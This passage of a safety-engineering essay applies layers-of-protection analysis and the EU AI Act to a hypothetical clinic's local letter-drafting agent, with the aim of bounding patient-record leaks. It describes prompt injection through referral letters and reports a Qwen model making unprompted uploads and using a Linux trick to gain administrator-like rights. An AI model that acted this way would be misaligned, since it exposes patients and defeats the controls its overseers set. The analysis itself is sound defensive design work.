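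Analog Devices lists 16 properties that safety software should have, which developers are supposed to achieve by following more than 200 requirements. A downloaded guard model has a defined configuration, since its weights don't change, but it does badly on simplicity, freedom from ambiguity and predictability, and its owner seldom has records of how the developer built it. A short set of blocking rules could have nearly all 16 properties. If a coding agent wrote the rules, a person would still have to produce the evidence that they have these properties, and Analog Devices leaves open whether that will be possible for AI-generated code.

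The most promising way to achieve a SIL is therefore an ordinary safeguard around the agent (the second row of the table). A guard model can still count as protection outside the standard, but with a PFD no lower than 0.1.

The new edition adds requirements on common-cause failures, which should discourage owners from counting several layers on one computer as separate. But the IEC says that, apart from the hazard and risk analysis, the series sets no requirements for deliberate attacks and refers engineers to separate security standards. Hostile text placed in a document to mislead an agent is such an attack. The standard is also about physical safety, so a law firm worried about leaked files would be using its methods voluntarily.

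Al-Refai and colleagues call for graded certification of agents, similar to the schemes in aviation and car making. Such a scheme could set requirements for harms as different as a leaked file and an explosion, but so far it is only a proposal.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

Unlike the standards, the European Union's AI Act is law, but it applies its strictest duties only to uses it classifies as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants. A law firm's agent that updates draft briefs would probably not count as high-risk, but it would if the firm used it to sort job applications.

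Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system has to design it to record events automatically, and the organisation that uses it has to keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The logs can stay on site. The Act doesn't require a chained log, so the organisation would have to add that protection itself. A firm that builds its own hiring agent from downloaded weights may also count as the provider, and would then have both sets of duties.

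The Act also requires that human overseers be able to understand the system's limits, resist trusting it too readily, overrule it, and stop it in a safe state. If an agent is halfway through moving a firm's accounts, a stop button that only ends the program might not leave the system in a safe state.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

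The Act lets an AI model serve as a safety component, for example in the supply of electricity, but treats this as a high-risk use. It sets no safety integrity level (SIL) or maximum failure rate. A firm could therefore meet the oversight duty with a trained employee who watches the agent and can stop it. The firm could still get almost no credit for that person in a layers of protection analysis (LOPA), because Anthropic's testers refused so few of the planted dangerous commands.

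## A worked analysis of one local agent

A hypothetical clinic uses an agent to draft letters to patients and other doctors. The model, the harness and the patient records are all on one clinic computer, which connects to the internet through a router. This arrangement is attractive because of a belief Cohere describes, that an organisation's data can't leave the building if it runs the model on its own servers. The hazard in this layers of protection analysis (LOPA) is that a patient record leaves over the network. A letter containing the wrong patient's details would need a separate analysis.

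Only one number in the analysis comes from observing an agent at work, and applying it to the clinic requires an assumption.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 500,000 a year | Assumption: 100 letters a day, 20 calls per letter, 250 days |
| Unprompted uploads | 1 in 100,000 calls | Cohere's upper limit for a Qwen model; assumed to hold for this agent |
| Uploads that contain a patient record | All of them | Assumption |
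| Target | 0.001 leaks a year | Assumption |
| Probability of failure on demand (PFD) of a network block | 0.01 | Assumption |
| PFD of the guard model | 0.1 | Assumption, which the clinic would have to support by testing |
| PFD of human approval | 0.1 | Assumption |
| Chance that one mistake defeats two network blocks | 0.0001 | Assumption |

The target amounts to one leak in 1,000 years for a single clinic. If 1,000 clinics copied the design, there would be about one leak among them every year.

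Cohere's rate could be too high or too low for the clinic. Franzen reports the rate per evaluation call, and a call in a security test may have little in common with a tool call in a clinic. An agent that can only open records and save drafts also has fewer ways to attempt an upload than one with a command line. But some home users of Qwen models logged odd requests far more often than Cohere did. Counting every upload as a leaked record is cautious, because the upload Cohere published contained only a fixed test string.

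### An unprompted upload

The agent makes 500,000 calls a year and attempts at most one upload per 100,000 calls, or five uploads a year. To keep leaks to 0.001 a year, the clinic's layers need a combined probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.001 ÷ 5, or 0.0002. Testing the combined layers directly would take about 15,000 varied attempts without a leak to show this, so the clinic has to estimate the figure from the PFDs of the separate layers.

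Suppose the clinic starts with a firewall on the agent's computer that blocks all outgoing connections, a guard model that checks each tool call, and a doctor who approves the agent's work. The table shows the results for this design and for two later versions of the analysis.

| Layers that receive credit | Combined PFD | Leaks a year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer's firewall, guard model, doctor | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 | 0.0005 | Meets the target |
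| Computer's firewall, guard model | 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 | 0.005 | Misses it fivefold |
| Computer's firewall, router's firewall | 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.0001 = 0.0002 | 0.001 | Just meets it |

The original design passes only because it counts the doctor as a safety layer, but the doctor never sees the upload. The doctor reads the finished letter after the harness has run the 20 or so tool calls behind it. Nothing alerts the doctor to an upload, and the Health and Safety Executive's simplest advice is to give an incomplete alarm layer no credit. Constantin quotes Cohere's warning that on a laptop with normal network access, the upload would have reached the foreign server "before anyone noticed".

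The clinic could set the harness to require the doctor's approval before every call, but the doctor would then get 2,000 prompts a day. Anthropic's testers reviewed far fewer prompts and still missed most of the dangerous commands planted among them.

Without the doctor, the clinic needs another layer, so it adds a rule to the router that refuses all connections from the agent's computer. The two firewalls run on separate devices, so a crash or a bad update on one leaves the other working. If they failed independently, their joint PFD would be 0.0001. But one technician wrote both rules, so the analysis adds another 0.0001 for the chance of the same mistake in both.

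The guard model gets no credit in this version, so the clinic does not have to justify a PFD for a small local model. The clinic should still run it, because if its PFD were 0.1 and its misses were unrelated to the firewalls' failures, expected leaks would fall to 0.0001 a year.

The two devices could easily share a mistake. Before a computer contacts a website, it normally sends the site's name to a lookup service, which returns the numerical address. Software can send data out by hiding it in the names it looks up. A technician who thinks of leaks as web traffic might block web traffic but allow name lookups on both devices. The Health and Safety Executive's guidance on cross-checking describes the same problem in people. A check has no benefit if the checker relies on the same wrong information as the person who made the error.

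The 0.0002 also leaves very little room for maintenance. Suppose the agent works eight hours a day for 250 days, or 2,000 hours a year (another assumption). Even if neither firewall ever failed, the clinic could have both open for only 24 minutes a year while the agent was working. A technician who opened both for an hour to download an update, with the agent still working, would use up two and a half years' allowance. Stopping the agent first would avoid this with almost no disruption.

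### What five demands a year do to the calculation

The table of PFDs for safety integrity levels (SILs) applies to layers that act at most once a year. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) gives a common range for demands of one in ten years to one in 10,000 years. The clinic's rate is 50 times the highest rate in that range. LOPA also normally rests on the assumption that demands are rare, according to *High/Continuous Demand Hazardous Scenarios in LOPA* (2016).

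If the clinic used the table for rare demands anyway, a PFD of 0.0002 would fall in SIL 3, but in the table for frequent demands, a target of 0.001 a year (about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ an hour) is only SIL 2. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) recommends the hourly measure for frequent demands because a PFD can lead engineers to build more protection than they need. The clinic can't claim either level because its firewalls don't meet the standard's other requirements.

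The hourly measure would also be a poor fit for the clinic because it treats every dangerous failure as an accident. That is reasonable if a demand nearly always arrives before anybody finds the fault. With five attempted uploads a year, the average gap is 73 days. At least one upload will probably be attempted during a fault that lasts until a yearly test, but probably not during one that lasts only until the next day's test.

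Multiplying the demand rate by the PFD still gives the correct average number of leaks, but the leaks tend to come in clusters. Suppose the router's firewall is the clinic's only protection, it breaks once in 50 years, and somebody tests it once a year. A fault then lasts half a year on average, the PFD is 0.01, and the product is 0.05 leaks a year. These leaks can't be separate accidents 20 years apart, because the firewall breaks only once in 50 years. During an average fault, the agent attempts two or three uploads, and they all get out. If the attempts come at random times, the clinic has a spell of leaks about once in 60 years, with about three leaks in each.

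At a fuel depot, the first overflow reveals that the trip is broken. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* likewise assumes that a real demand reveals a fault, even one that proof tests miss. But in the clinic, nobody would notice if the firewall let an upload through, so the leaks would continue until somebody tested it.

Suppose a test tries to upload an invented patient record each morning and stops the agent if the upload succeeds. A fault of this kind then lasts half a day on average instead of half a year, which lowers the firewall's PFD from 0.01 to about 0.00003. A fault has less than a 1% chance of coinciding with a real upload.

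Guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) limits the formula for hidden faults to layers that face at most one demand a year and two demands per test. The clinic exceeds both limits with yearly tests. With daily tests, it still exceeds the yearly limit but easily meets the per-test limit, which is arguably the one that matters for the arithmetic.

However, the clinic can't apply the 0.00003 to its whole firewall. HSE notes elsewhere that such calculations typically assume that a test reveals every dangerous fault, but a daily test that attempts a web upload will pass even if name lookups are unrestricted. Suppose that daily tests reveal half of the failures behind each firewall's PFD of 0.01, though the true share depends on how varied the tests are. Each firewall's PFD then falls to about 0.005, and the joint PFD is 0.005 × 0.005 + 0.0001, or 0.000125. Expected leaks fall from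 0.001 to about 0.0006 a year. The shared mistake, which the tests were assumed not to reveal, causes four-fifths of the remaining leaks.

### A malicious instruction in an incoming letter

Other doctors send the clinic referral letters, which the agent reads before it drafts a reply. Someone could hide an instruction in a letter telling the agent to send patient records to an outside address. There seems to be no published figure for how often this happens to clinics. The analysis assumes that the clinic receives 10,000 documents a year, that one in 10,000 contains such an instruction, and that the agent always obeys. This gives one demand a year.

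The simplest form of LOPA gives no credit to a layer that shares a part with the initiating event. Here the initiating event is a piece of text, so by analogy a layer should get no credit if the text can influence it, either because the layer reads the text or because the agent could switch the layer off while following the text's instructions.

| Layer | PFD for an unprompted upload | PFD for a malicious instruction | Reason for the change |
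|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 0.1 | 1 | The text may reach it in the document or in the agent's tool calls |
| Doctor | 1 | 1 | None: the doctor still doesn't see the call |
| Computer's firewall | 0.01 | 1 | The text can tell the agent to look for a way to change it |
| Router's firewall | 0.01 | 0.01 | None: the agent has no login to the router |

This analysis gives no credit to the computer's firewall, even though the agent's account shouldn't be able to change it, because agents sometimes find ways around missing permissions. Constantin describes another, offline test by Cohere in which the same Qwen model tried to create a RAM disk (a temporary drive in the computer's memory) without administrator rights. When the system refused, the model used a Linux trick to give itself a form of those rights, though nobody had instructed it to attack anything. The trick wouldn't necessarily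 work on a firewall, but an attacker could tell the agent to keep trying others.

Only the router remains, so the clinic should expect 1 × 0.01, or 0.01 leaks a year. This is ten times the target, although the same design met the target for unprompted uploads. The router's 0.01 is also optimistic here, because an attacker would probably try name lookups early, while a model that uploads files unprompted is unlikely to use them.

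The clinic can restore a second layer by putting a hardware firewall with its own password between the computer and the router. If the agent can't reach the settings of either device, each keeps its PFD of 0.01. With the allowance for a shared mistake, the expected number of leaks falls to 0.0002 a year. The computer's own firewall gets no credit in this calculation, but it stays on because it may still stop a less determined attack.

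A malicious letter could also make the agent copy another patient's details into its reply. A network block would not stop this, because the clinic would send the reply itself. The best protection is probably a permission that lets the agent open only the record of the patient it is writing about. Software outside the model would have to grant this permission based on the appointment list, because a patient's name in the incoming letter could be part of the attack. This permission would also limit the damage from an upload to one record. If the agent could open the whole database, a single upload might expose every patient, and the clinic would need a much stricter target.

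### Adding the scenarios together

The target covers all the initiating events together, as it did for the petrol tank. A design that only just meets the target for one scenario therefore leaves no allowance for any other.

| Layers that receive credit | Leaks a year from unprompted uploads | Leaks a year from malicious instructions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer's firewall and router | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
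| Hardware firewall and router | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.0012 |
| Hardware firewall and router, with daily tests | 0.0006 | 0.0001 | 0.0008 |

Moving the credited protection off the agent's computer reduces the total from 11 times the target to just above the target, and adding daily tests brings it below. (Before rounding, the last row adds up to 0.00075.) The clinic analysis stopped at two scenarios, but there may be more. The Health and Safety Executive suggests looking for others by asking how the accident could happen during normal running, start-up, shutdown and maintenance in turn, ignoring the safeguards at first. At the clinic, this might show that a technician could connect the computer to a phone's wireless network during a repair, which would bypass both devices.

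### Changing the assumptions

The next table takes the last design, with daily tests, and changes one assumption at a time. Results are multiples of the target, so anything above 1 fails. With the original assumptions, the result is 0.75.

| Assumption | Value used | Result if ten times better | Result if ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted uploads | 5 a year | 0.19 | 6.4 |
| Malicious instructions that the agent obeys | 1 a year | 0.64 | 1.9 |
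| PFD of each firewall | 0.005 | 0.60 | 15.6 |
| Chance that one mistake defeats both firewalls | 0.0001 | 0.21 | 6.2 |

The firewalls' PFDs appear to matter most, because raising both tenfold multiplies the result by about 20. But the clinic has a good chance of noticing firewalls that bad, since one that lets 5% of attempts through should have a 95% chance of failing at least one of 59 varied tests. A process engineer would still assume a PFD of at least 0.1 for each firewall, which would make expected leaks about 60 times the target.

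The clinic can also check the upload rate. If the agent attempted 50 uploads a year instead of five, the outside firewalls' logs would show a refused connection about once a week. The clinic would need to keep checking, because the rate can change. The Health and Safety Executive warns that a depot may fill a tank more often for commercial reasons without anybody revisiting the analysis. Similarly, a clinic that began using its agent for prescriptions and insurance forms could double its tool calls without noticing that it had doubled its risk.

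The analysis depends most on the assumption that the two firewalls are separate. If they always failed together, the clinic would effectively have one firewall, and expected leaks would be 30 times the target. The logs and daily tests might not reveal this, because whoever forgot name lookups in both firewalls' rules would probably forget them in the tests too. The outcome of the malicious-letter scenario also depends on this separation, since the original pair of firewalls failed there because the agent might reach one of them.

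The assumed chance of a shared mistake is also optimistic. In the beta-factor model, 0.0001 out of a PFD of 0.005 means the firewalls share 2% of their failures. For similar pieces of equipment on oil and gas installations, researchers estimated 11% to 20%. With those figures, the clinic would miss its target by a factor of three to six. Two firewalls from different makers may share fewer failures than that, but having one technician configure both raises the figure.

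A third firewall would hardly help if the same technician configured it. It would be better for a second person to write the rules for one device without seeing the other's. That person could also design the daily tests from a record of everything the computer tries to send, including name lookups, so that the tests don't depend on the technician's idea of what counts as a leak. If one technician makes a dangerous mistake in both devices' rules one time in 100, and the second person's tests catch 99 in 100 of those mistakes, the chance of an undetected one is 1 in 10,000. Both rates are assumptions, but the clinic could estimate the second by planting mistakes and counting how many the tests catch.

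This clinic has a simpler option, because drafting letters from records on the same computer doesn't require the internet. Staff could unplug the network cable, remove the wireless card, and carry documents in and finished letters out by hand. The process industry's limit of 0.1 applies to instrumented systems, not to simple mechanical protection such as a pressure relief valve, and physically disconnecting the computer seems closer to mechanical protection. The analysis would then depend mainly on how often somebody reconnects the computer. A receptionist who knows nothing about firewalls can check for a cable every morning.
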